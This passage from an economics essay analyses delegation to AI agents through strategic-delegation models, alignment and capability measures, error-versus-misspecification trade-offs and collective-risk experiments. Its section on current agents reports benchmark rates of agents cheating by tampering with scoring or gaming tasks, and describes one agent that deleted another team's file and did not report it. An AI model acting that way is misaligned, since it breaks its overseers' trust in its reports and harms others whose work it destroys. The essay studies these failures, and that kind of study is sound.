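This works only if the agent changes things slowly compared with how fast the principal reacts. Suppose the purchasing agent raises its discount by 1 each week. A firm that checks every week will notice at a discount of 6 that its gain has fallen from 2.5 to 2.4, and can add quality to the objective. A firm that checks every ten weeks finds its whole gain gone, and one that checks every twenty weeks is losing 20 per unit. The principal must also remain able to change the objective or stop the agent.

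Both requirements are harder to meet when the agent deals with outsiders. It may sign hundreds of contracts between checks, and changing its objective doesn't cancel the contracts it has already signed.

### When a different objective earns more

In all these examples, the principal would like the agent to share its objective exactly. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, points out that a principal may get better results from an agent whose preferences differ from its own. Suppose a firm is considering entering a monopolist's market. After entry, the monopolist would earn more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so the firm would not believe a threat of war. But if the monopolist has handed the decision to a manager who likes price wars, the firm stays out and the monopolist keeps its profits.

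Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, apply this idea to firms that choose how much to produce. Take two firms with the same unit cost, and suppose that price minus cost equals 12 minus their total output. The first firm's profit is

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs. An agent that maximises this profit produces (12 − q₂)/2. If both agents maximise profit, each produces 4, price minus cost is 4, and each firm earns 16.

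Now the first firm adds a bonus of k per unit of output to its agent's objective. Nobody has to pay this bonus, because it is only a number that the agent tries to increase. The agent now produces (12 + k − q₂)/2, while the rival's agent still produces (12 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives

q₁ = 4 + 2k/3 and q₂ = 4 − k/3.

The first firm's profit, without the imaginary bonus, is (4 + 2k/3)(4 − k/3). It is highest at k = 3, where the first firm produces 6 and earns 18, while its rival produces 3 and earns 9. The rival's agent cuts its output because its opponent will produce a large amount anyway, and selling more would lower the price further.

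In Fershtman and Judd's model, the agent gets a bonus for revenue instead of output. This has the same effect, because an agent that cares partly about revenue gives less weight to costs. If each unit costs 10, a bonus of 3 per unit of output is equivalent to telling the agent that each unit costs 7.

The rival can do the same. If both firms choose their bonuses at the same time, knowing how the agents will respond, each picks 2.4.

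| Bonus in each agent's objective | Outputs | Price minus cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| 0 and 2.4 | 3.2 and 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.24 and 17.92 |

Both firms would prefer the first row to the third, but neither can get there alone. A firm that returns to the true objective while its rival keeps the bonus earns 10.24 instead of 11.52. The choice of objective is another prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

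The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. If they sell similar but not identical products and choose prices, a firm wants its agent to be less aggressive, because a higher price encourages the rival to raise its own. Suppose each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Two profit-maximising agents charge 4 and earn 32 each. If each firm tells its agent to act as if every unit cost about 0.55 to produce, both charge about 4.36 and earn 33.3 each, so this time both firms gain at their customers' expense.

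The best distortion also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd show that the best distortion shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. The effect therefore matters mainly in markets with a few large sellers.

### Rivals have to know about it

The bonus of 3 raises the first firm's profit only because the rival's agent reacts to it. If the firm adds the bonus secretly, the rival's agent expects a profit maximiser and produces 4. The first firm's agent then produces 5.5, price minus cost falls to 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75 instead of 16. When the objective is secret, the firm does best by telling its agent to maximise profit. The rival can work this out too, so each firm earns 16 again.

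Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reaches this conclusion for contracts in general. A contract that outsiders can't see doesn't convince them that the agent is committed to anything, as long as everyone knows that the principal could have written one that solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these assumptions typically fail. A principal may then include terms purely to motivate the agent or share risk with it, and as a side effect those terms can make the agent's behaviour in the game credible. A similar case in AI might be a firm that uses a standard model whose behaviour everyone knows and the firm can't easily change.

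Announcing the bonus is not enough, because the first firm can gain by secretly removing it. If the rival believes that the first firm's agent has a bonus of 3, the rival produces 3. The first firm then does best by removing the bonus, so that its agent produces 4.5 and the firm earns 20.25 instead of the 18 it would earn by keeping the bonus. The rival should therefore ignore any announcement it can't check. In a dissertation on managers' pay, Bloomfield likewise notes that rewarding revenue raises profits in these models only if firms credibly disclose the pay package.

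Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, partly because their contracts last long enough for repeated dealings to reveal those incentives. That assumption is less safe for AI agents, since a firm can rewrite a prompt in seconds. A rival needs to be able to predict how the agent will respond and to know that the firm won't change the agent soon afterwards. It doesn't need to identify the agent's objective, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

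A principal can protect itself against an incomplete objective by revising it regularly, but if it can do so at any time, it can also drop the bonus as soon as its rival has cut back. To gain from strategic delegation, the firm would have to give up some of its freedom to revise the objective, for instance by letting an outside party control the agent's settings, and it would then be slower to correct anything it had left out.

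### What "better specified" means

An objective can be better specified because it is closer to what the principal wants, or because it earns the principal more once others have responded. Pure profit is closer to what the first firm wants, but a visible bonus of 3 earns the firm more. Although the bonus differs from what the firm wants, it isn't a misspecified objective as defined here, because faultless execution doesn't disappoint the firm.

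Common measures of alignment capture only the first sense. Sourbut and colleagues compare the agent's payoffs with the principal's, so they would rate the agent with the bonus as less aligned even though its firm earns more. They say they don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, but they prove that good control of each agent is not enough. Even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium can be far worse for the principals than another available outcome. The two firms are a mild example. With faithful agents they earn 16 each, but they could earn 18 each if each produced 3.

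An auditor who tests the first firm's agent in isolation would thus report the bonus as a fault, and removing it would cost the firm 2. This doesn't justify leaving accidental distortions in place, however. An accidental distortion is unlikely to be the right size, and against a profit-maximising rival any bonus above 6 is worse than none. It may also be in the wrong direction, since an agent that overvalues volume would hurt its firm in the market where firms compete on price. Rivals usually won't know about the distortion either, and then even a bonus of the right size loses money. A firm that wants a strategic objective should choose it deliberately and test it against opponents that respond to it.

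### How often current agents pursue something else

An agent's objective can come from its training as well as from its principal's instructions. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it has learned to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. A firm that buys access to a finished model cannot control the part of the objective that comes from training.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures one result of such training. Its test of "reward hacking" gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its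 purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not file a report.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its cheating rate.

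Even a low rate of cheating matters for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once over 100 independent opportunities.

The figures depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. The model with the next lowest rate on CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop the test, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. Where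 such an instruction is enough, the original instructions probably had the kind of gap that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe.

Detection is imperfect too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its counts of cheating as minimum estimates because the language model that reviews the runs can miss cases. The counts also don't establish why an agent acted as it did, since the agent that deleted the other team's file may have believed that nobody needed it.

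Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and lets anyone use the results, but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The agents' tasks are ordinary work, so the rates don't show how the same models would bargain with a rival. Publishing the rates still affects strategic dealings, because a trading partner can look up how often a model cheated. Suppose a customer pays 10 in advance for work that is worth 14 if the agent does it and nothing if the agent fakes it. If the customer takes the published rates at face value, it expects work worth 13.4 on average from an agent that cheats 4.1% of the time and 6.9 from one that cheats 50.9% of the time. It will turn down the second agent or insist on inspecting the work, and that agent's principal is worse off even on the jobs its agent would have done honestly.

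## Deciding which to improve first

A firm that has estimated how often its agent slips and how often it pursues the wrong goal can work out what it would gain by reducing either. Suppose the right action is worth 10 to the principal, and the action that a misspecified objective leads to is worth −4. An execution error produces some other action, worth 2 on average. If the objective is wrong with probability m and the error rate is ε, the principal's expected payoff is

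V = (1 − ε)(10(1 − m) − 4m) + 2ε = (1 − ε)(10 − 14m) + 2ε.

An objective that a firm distorts on purpose to influence its rivals doesn't count towards m. The table starts from an error rate of 10% and an objective that is wrong in 20% of decisions.

| Change | Expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.68 | – |
| ε halved to 5% | 6.94 | 0.26 |
| m halved to 10% | 7.94 | 1.26 |
| Both halved | 8.27 | 1.59 |

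Improving the objective gains nearly five times as much as improving execution. Doing both gains slightly more than the sum of the two, because reliable execution is worth more when the agent intends the right action.

There is a quicker way to rank the two. Halving ε gains ε(8 − 14m)/2, and halving m gains 14m(1 − ε)/2. Both expressions contain the term −7mε, so it drops out of the comparison, and halving the error rate is better only if

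8ε > 14m.

The principal loses 8 when an error replaces the right action and 14 when a wrong objective does. With an error rate of 10%, improving execution comes first only if m is below about 5.7%. The same test works for any equal percentage cut in the error rate and m.

The sizes of the losses matter as much as their probabilities. In the earlier example of perishable goods, a mistaken order was worth 8 or −90 with equal probability, or −41 on average. The average loss from an error is then 51 instead of 8. Since 51 × 0.1 is more than 14 × 0.2, improving execution comes first, even though the agent has the wrong objective twice as often as it makes an execution error.

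### Adding the costs

A check on execution usually costs something for every decision, while a revised objective is mostly a one-off expense. Suppose a check that halves the error rate costs 0.02 per decision, and a revision that halves m costs 500 once. After n decisions, the check has gained 0.24n and the revision 1.26n − 500. The check is the better purchase if the agent will make fewer than about 490 decisions, and the revision is better if it will make more. A firm that expects many more decisions than that should buy both.

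An easy repair can come first even if it fixes the smaller problem. In the worked diagnosis of the purchasing agent, the objective caused about 12 breaches of the price limit and execution caused about 10. Changing the default on a form would address the execution errors in minutes, while fixing the objective means rewriting the instruction to close every negotiation, which requires the firm to decide which deals it is willing to lose.

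Finding out that an objective is wrong may take more work than correcting it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that automated work will become abundant while trustworthy verification stays scarce. "Execution" in that paper means getting work done by machine, so the prediction doesn't imply that low error rates will be easy to achieve. It does fit how the two kinds of failure are detected. Software can often catch a slip by comparing the agent's decision with the order it sent, but only someone who knows what the principal wanted can tell that the decision served the wrong goal.

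These calculations also leave out how other parties might react. A partner might begin to cooperate once the agent's error rate falls below a threshold, or an owner might take more risks with a safer agent.

### When better execution makes things worse

Above m = 4/7 (about 57%), the agent's intended action is worth less than 2 on average, so a random error improves the expected payoff. At m = 0.7, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% lowers the expected payoff from 0.38 to 0.29. A principal that knew this would stop using the agent.

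The same thing can happen unnoticed in part of an agent's work. Suppose m is 20% because the objective is always wrong in one situation out of five and always right in the others. Halving the error rate then gains 0.4 per decision in the four good situations and loses 0.3 in the bad one. The average gain is still 0.26, but a firm could do better by adding checks only where it trusts the objective.

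Alternatively, m = 20% can mean that there is one chance in five that the whole objective is wrong. Over 100 decisions, the firm then earns 920 on average if the objective is right and loses 340 if it is wrong. The expected total is still 668, but the risk is very different. In this case, the firm can learn from early results. If it reviews the first ten decisions and switches off an agent with the wrong objective, it loses 34 instead of 340, and the expected total rises by about 61, to 729. This gain is roughly half of what the firm would get by halving m, and the review may be much cheaper.

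In a strategic interaction, m can also grow. A wrong objective is predictable, so a counterpart that discovers it can create situations where it does harm. The purchasing agent breached its limit in 97% of replays when a supplier threatened to walk away, but only 12 of its 200 negotiations involved a successful threat of this kind. If suppliers learned to make the threat in half of all negotiations, the agent would breach its limit in about 97 out of 200. Random slips are harder to provoke, although a supplier that knew about the form's default could open with an absurdly high quote and wait for the agent to leave it in place. A firm that ranks repairs by past losses will tend to underestimate failures that others can trigger.

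### When several agents have to succeed

Execution errors in different agents tend to be independent, because a dropped message in one system has nothing to do with a misplaced click in another. Copies of one model tend to share a wrong objective, because they share the training that produced it. If ten agents each fail 10% of the time, the average number of failures is one whether the failures are independent or shared, but the chance that a joint task succeeds is different.

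| Agents that must succeed | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 99.99% | 90% |
| At least 8 | 93% | 90% |
| At least 9 | 74% | 90% |
| All 10 | 35% | 90% |

Independent failures do little harm when a group has enough spare members, but a single failure can stop a group that has none. The number of spares can therefore change whether independent or shared failures should be fixed first. Suppose each of ten agents has an independent error rate of 5%, and there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a wrong objective and fail.

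| Change | All 10 must succeed | At least 8 must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 93.9% |
| Error rate halved | 74% | 94.8% |
| Chance of a wrong objective halved | 58% | 96.4% |

Improving execution should come first if all ten agents must succeed, and improving the objective should come first if eight are enough. Buying agents from different developers doesn't always help, because if each agent's objective were wrong independently of the others', the chance that all ten succeed would fall from 57% to 36%.

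Errors by models from different developers may not be very independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, and concludes that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. That measure exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Three forecasters that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they would all be scored against the same outcomes.

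Both findings concern wrong answers, which are closer to false beliefs than to wrong objectives or slips, but they are still a reason to test for shared failures instead of assuming independence. Individual users have little reason to worry about shared failures on their own. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

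### Measuring alignment and capability separately

When there are several principals, how well the agents work together also matters. Sourbut and colleagues therefore use four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | Identical preferences |
| Individual capability | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could get against the others' play | A best response |
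| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the agents' joint payoff | All agents want the same thing |
| Collective capability | The agents' joint payoff with the worst result of each pursuing its own interest | The best joint result their individual capabilities allow |

Individual alignment compares two sets of preferences after putting their payoffs on a common scale. Each payoff table is rescaled by subtracting a constant from every payoff and dividing by the overall size of what remains, so that changing the unit of payoff makes no difference. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled tables, so opposite preferences score 0.

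In their version of the car game, the cars have the payoffs given at the beginning, but the passengers value the outcomes as follows.

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

For the worked example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract 3 from every payoff and divide by the largest remaining absolute value. Row by row, the first passenger's payoffs become −1, 0, 1 and 0, and its car's become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. The largest gap between their payoffs in any cell is 4/3, so their alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. The second car's alignment with its passenger is 5/6, and the two cars' collective alignment is 1/3.

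Without errors, both cars take the autobahn, and the passengers get a total of 5. The best possible total is 10, with the first car on the beachfront. The first car is the worse aligned of the two, and giving it its passenger's preferences is enough to reach that total. Giving only the second car its passenger's preferences leaves the first car on the autobahn, and the total can't exceed 6.

Better execution doesn't help these passengers, because whenever the first car takes the beachfront by mistake, its passenger gets 4 instead of 2 and the other passenger gets 6 instead of 3. It is also hard to infer the passengers' payoffs from the cars' payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues calculate that if the cars achieve a total of 7 out of a possible 8, the passengers' total could be anywhere from 5.5 to 9.1.

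### What the measures guarantee

Their main theorem puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could achieve. The ceiling is

(4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, sᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of agents, and K is a constant that depends on how the analyst measures distance. The bracket covers the agents' joint shortfall. w₀ is their average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, w₁ is the worst they might get given their actual individual capabilities, w* is the best they could get, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. R is a remainder, which can be zero if the agents give each party the same relative weight as the principals do.

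That last condition can matter even when agents copy their principals' preferences exactly and cooperate perfectly. Such agents reach an outcome where no principal can gain without another losing, but not necessarily the one with the highest total for the principals. In the car game, the second passenger has three times as much at stake as the first, but the cars treat the two as equally important.

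A second bound, which uses collective alignment, limits the gap between the best achievable average and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, the ideal average is 6 and the best achievable is 4, because they can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

These results are upper bounds on the loss, so they don't predict its actual size. The first bound falls whenever agents become more capable, even in cases like the first car's, where more capable play leaves the passengers worse off.

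Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games, varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The overall pattern persisted in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the ceilings became looser. Random games don't particularly resemble negotiations or markets, so this is weak evidence that alignment should come first in practice.

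In a further test, they estimated the measures from samples of play and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability, because measuring capability requires a comparison with results that the agents may never produce. But the samples included the payoffs of both agents and principals. A firm usually finds alignment harder to estimate, because it can replay decisions to estimate an error rate but can't look up its agent's real objective.

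### Perfect control of each agent is not enough

Even m = 0 and ε = 0 don't guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two principals each get 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. An agent that defects alone earns its principal 1 and leaves the other with 0. Two faithful and flawless agents both defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 and 0.01 closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs.

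A second proof shows that this does not require a sharp conflict of interest. It uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named it also gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each player therefore wants to name slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number allowed. As the range of numbers grows, the bonus becomes relatively trivial and the players' preferences become almost identical, but they still end up near the worst outcome.

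Principals in this position need a way for the agents to make binding agreements, or repeated interactions in which defection is punished. They gain nothing from giving the agents a better objective or reducing execution errors.

### One wrong setting or many small slips

So far, we have compared ε and m as properties of an agent that already exists. A person deciding whether to use an agent faces a related choice, because they may make errors during play if they play themselves, or make one when setting up the agent if they delegate. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of error in a mathematical model.

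Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% risk that everyone loses their remaining units. Players can follow one of five strategies. Three are to pay the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4). The reciprocal strategy is to start with 2 and then match the others' average, while the compensatory strategy is to start with 2 and then pay more when the others pay less.

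The model has three kinds of error:

- Players who act for themselves may pay the wrong amount in any round, which is an execution error.
- Players who program an agent may get any of its four settings wrong.
- Players who choose a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one of the five.

The last two are configuration errors. Players in a population of 100 tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

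All three kinds of error made groups less successful, but execution errors did the most damage at low error rates. Programmed agents did better than direct play up to an error rate of about 0.16, and ready-made agents did better up to about 0.45.

A group of six players who all intend to pay 2 every round shows why. Their payments add up to exactly the 120 they need. If they play for themselves, any of 60 payments can go wrong. At an error rate of 1%, with errors equally likely to be too high or too low, the group falls short about 20% of the time. If they program agents, only two of each agent's four settings affect play in this group, and the group falls short about 6% of the time. If they choose ready-made agents, they make only six choices, and three of the four possible wrong agents do no harm here, so the group falls short about 1.5% of the time.

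At high error rates, the order changes because many small slips partly cancel out, whereas an agent with the wrong setting repeats it every round. Terrucha and colleagues also found that the strategy of never paying spreads more easily when there are errors. It became more common as soon as execution errors appeared. It spread more slowly with configuration errors, but became the most common strategy at an error rate of about 0.18 for programmed agents and 0.3 for ready-made ones.

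Two assumptions favour delegation: that the agents never make execution errors of their own, and that people are as likely to get a setting wrong as to make a wrong payment. A real agent that made errors in 1% of rounds would bring the failure rate back to 20%. The researchers chose equal error rates because they had no experimental evidence for different rates.

The model also leaves out a cheap remedy. If one of the six players planned to pay an extra 2 units, the failure rate from 1% execution errors would fall from about 20% to about 3%. Each failure costs a player about 18 units on average, so the extra payment would save far more than it costs.

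### Why delegation did worse in an experiment

A later experiment with 460 people had less favourable results. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if the group missed it. Some played for themselves, and others programmed an agent that responded to the group's average payment and could switch to a second strategy once the account reached a chosen level. In each round, players had either three choices (0, 2 or 4) or five (0 to 4). An unannounced second game followed, for which people could reprogram their agents.

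With five choices, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with about 50% of those that delegated. With three choices, success rates did not differ significantly, but the delegating groups paid more. In the first game they paid 91.8 on average, well above the target, and in the second they paid 79.9.

Delegating groups were accurate but imprecise, since their average total was close to the target but individual groups ended far above or below it. If totals are spread evenly around the target, half of the groups fall short, however small the spread. Players who acted for themselves could watch the account and adjust their payments in the last few rounds, but the agents' owners couldn't intervene. A single switch between two strategies also gives only crude control over the total. An agent that divided the remaining shortfall by the number of rounds and players left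 would probably have done much better.

This largely explains the difference from the model. None of the model's strategies corrects the player's own earlier mistakes, so people who play directly cannot use their main advantage in the model. The model also treats every deviation as an error, whereas the people in the experiment may have programmed exactly what they wanted. They didn't know what the other three had programmed, and fixing their configuration errors would not have solved that problem.

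The risk level differed too. At a 50% risk, each player keeps 20 units if the group hits the target exactly, but also keeps 20 on average if the group contributes nothing, so any imprecision makes cooperating worse than contributing nothing. At a 90% risk, contributing nothing leaves each player only 4 units on average, so even an imprecise attempt is worthwhile. An earlier experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in which delegation did help, used the 90% risk, three choices and groups of six. Terrucha and colleagues suggest all three differences as possible reasons for the different results.

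Delegation may still have an advantage over time. People whose agents had failed in the first game raised their payments in the second, while groups that had played for themselves and failed paid less than those that had succeeded. But only 7 of the 44 groups that played for themselves failed the first game, so there is little evidence about how such groups react.

Language models have since played the original six-player game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 3,950 games. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero, although this could only reduce their own payoff. Several models could identify the strategy with the higher expected payoff but kept paying about the same amount.

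The prompt probably explains part of this, because it included an instruction that the group "must" reach the target but no goal for the individual player. When the researchers told the models that only their own cash payoff mattered, most paid less at zero risk. For a firm that wants its agent to maximise profit, stating that goal is an easy way to improve the objective. It isn't enough, because even with that instruction only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk.

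Huynh and colleagues also mixed different models in one group. If the other players had each paid exactly their fair share, a single agent that stopped paying in the last round often caused the group to fail, while groups that had overpaid could absorb the shortfall. Tests with six copies of the same model would not have exposed this weakness.

### Do firms pay enough for control?

A firm that ranks its own improvements correctly may still spend the wrong amount on them, because some of the effects fall on others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this problem for AI agents with the wrong objectives. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, they raise the probability of a common loss that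 destroys part of everyone's income. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding for the agent.

In the model, firms buy too much verification if there is no common risk. Each owner takes the current wage as given. But when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which increases demand for workers and raises wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. Each owner therefore expects a larger benefit from verification than firms get when they all verify more. With a common risk, verification also protects other firms, so more spending can help or hurt overall.

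The result is clearer if firms move money from AI capacity to verification. When a firm spends what is best for itself on each, the last dollar spent on either brings it the same return, so moving a small amount costs it almost nothing. Useful output stays about the same and diversion falls, which makes everyone better off when diversion creates a common risk. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install about 1.2 units of capacity and the agents divert 37% of it, so reducing diversion could bring a large gain. The 37% is only an illustration. When Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 7%.

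The model doesn't cover execution errors. It doesn't count an honest attempt that fails as diversion, so it can't show whether firms spend enough to prevent such failures. The stag hunt gives one reason to think they don't, since most of the benefit of a more reliable agent went to its partner.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, the provider of an AI agent and the platform on which the agent acts. It reaches the more conventional conclusion that the private incentive to invest in safety is too weak when the platform or third parties bear some of the harm. Unlike Pinter's result without common risk, this one assumes harm to outsiders.

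Including such harm in the formula for V changes the value of both improvements. Suppose the wrongly specified action also costs outsiders 6, and an execution error costs them 1. Halving m from 20% to 10% is then worth 1.26 to the firm and 0.54 to outsiders. If this improvement costs 1.5, the firm won't pay for it, although the total gain is 1.8. Halving the error rate leaves outsiders 0.01 worse off, because the agent carries out its wrong objective slightly more often. If the firm had to compensate outsiders in full, it would buy the better objective, and the value it puts on better execution would fall from 0.26 to 0.25.
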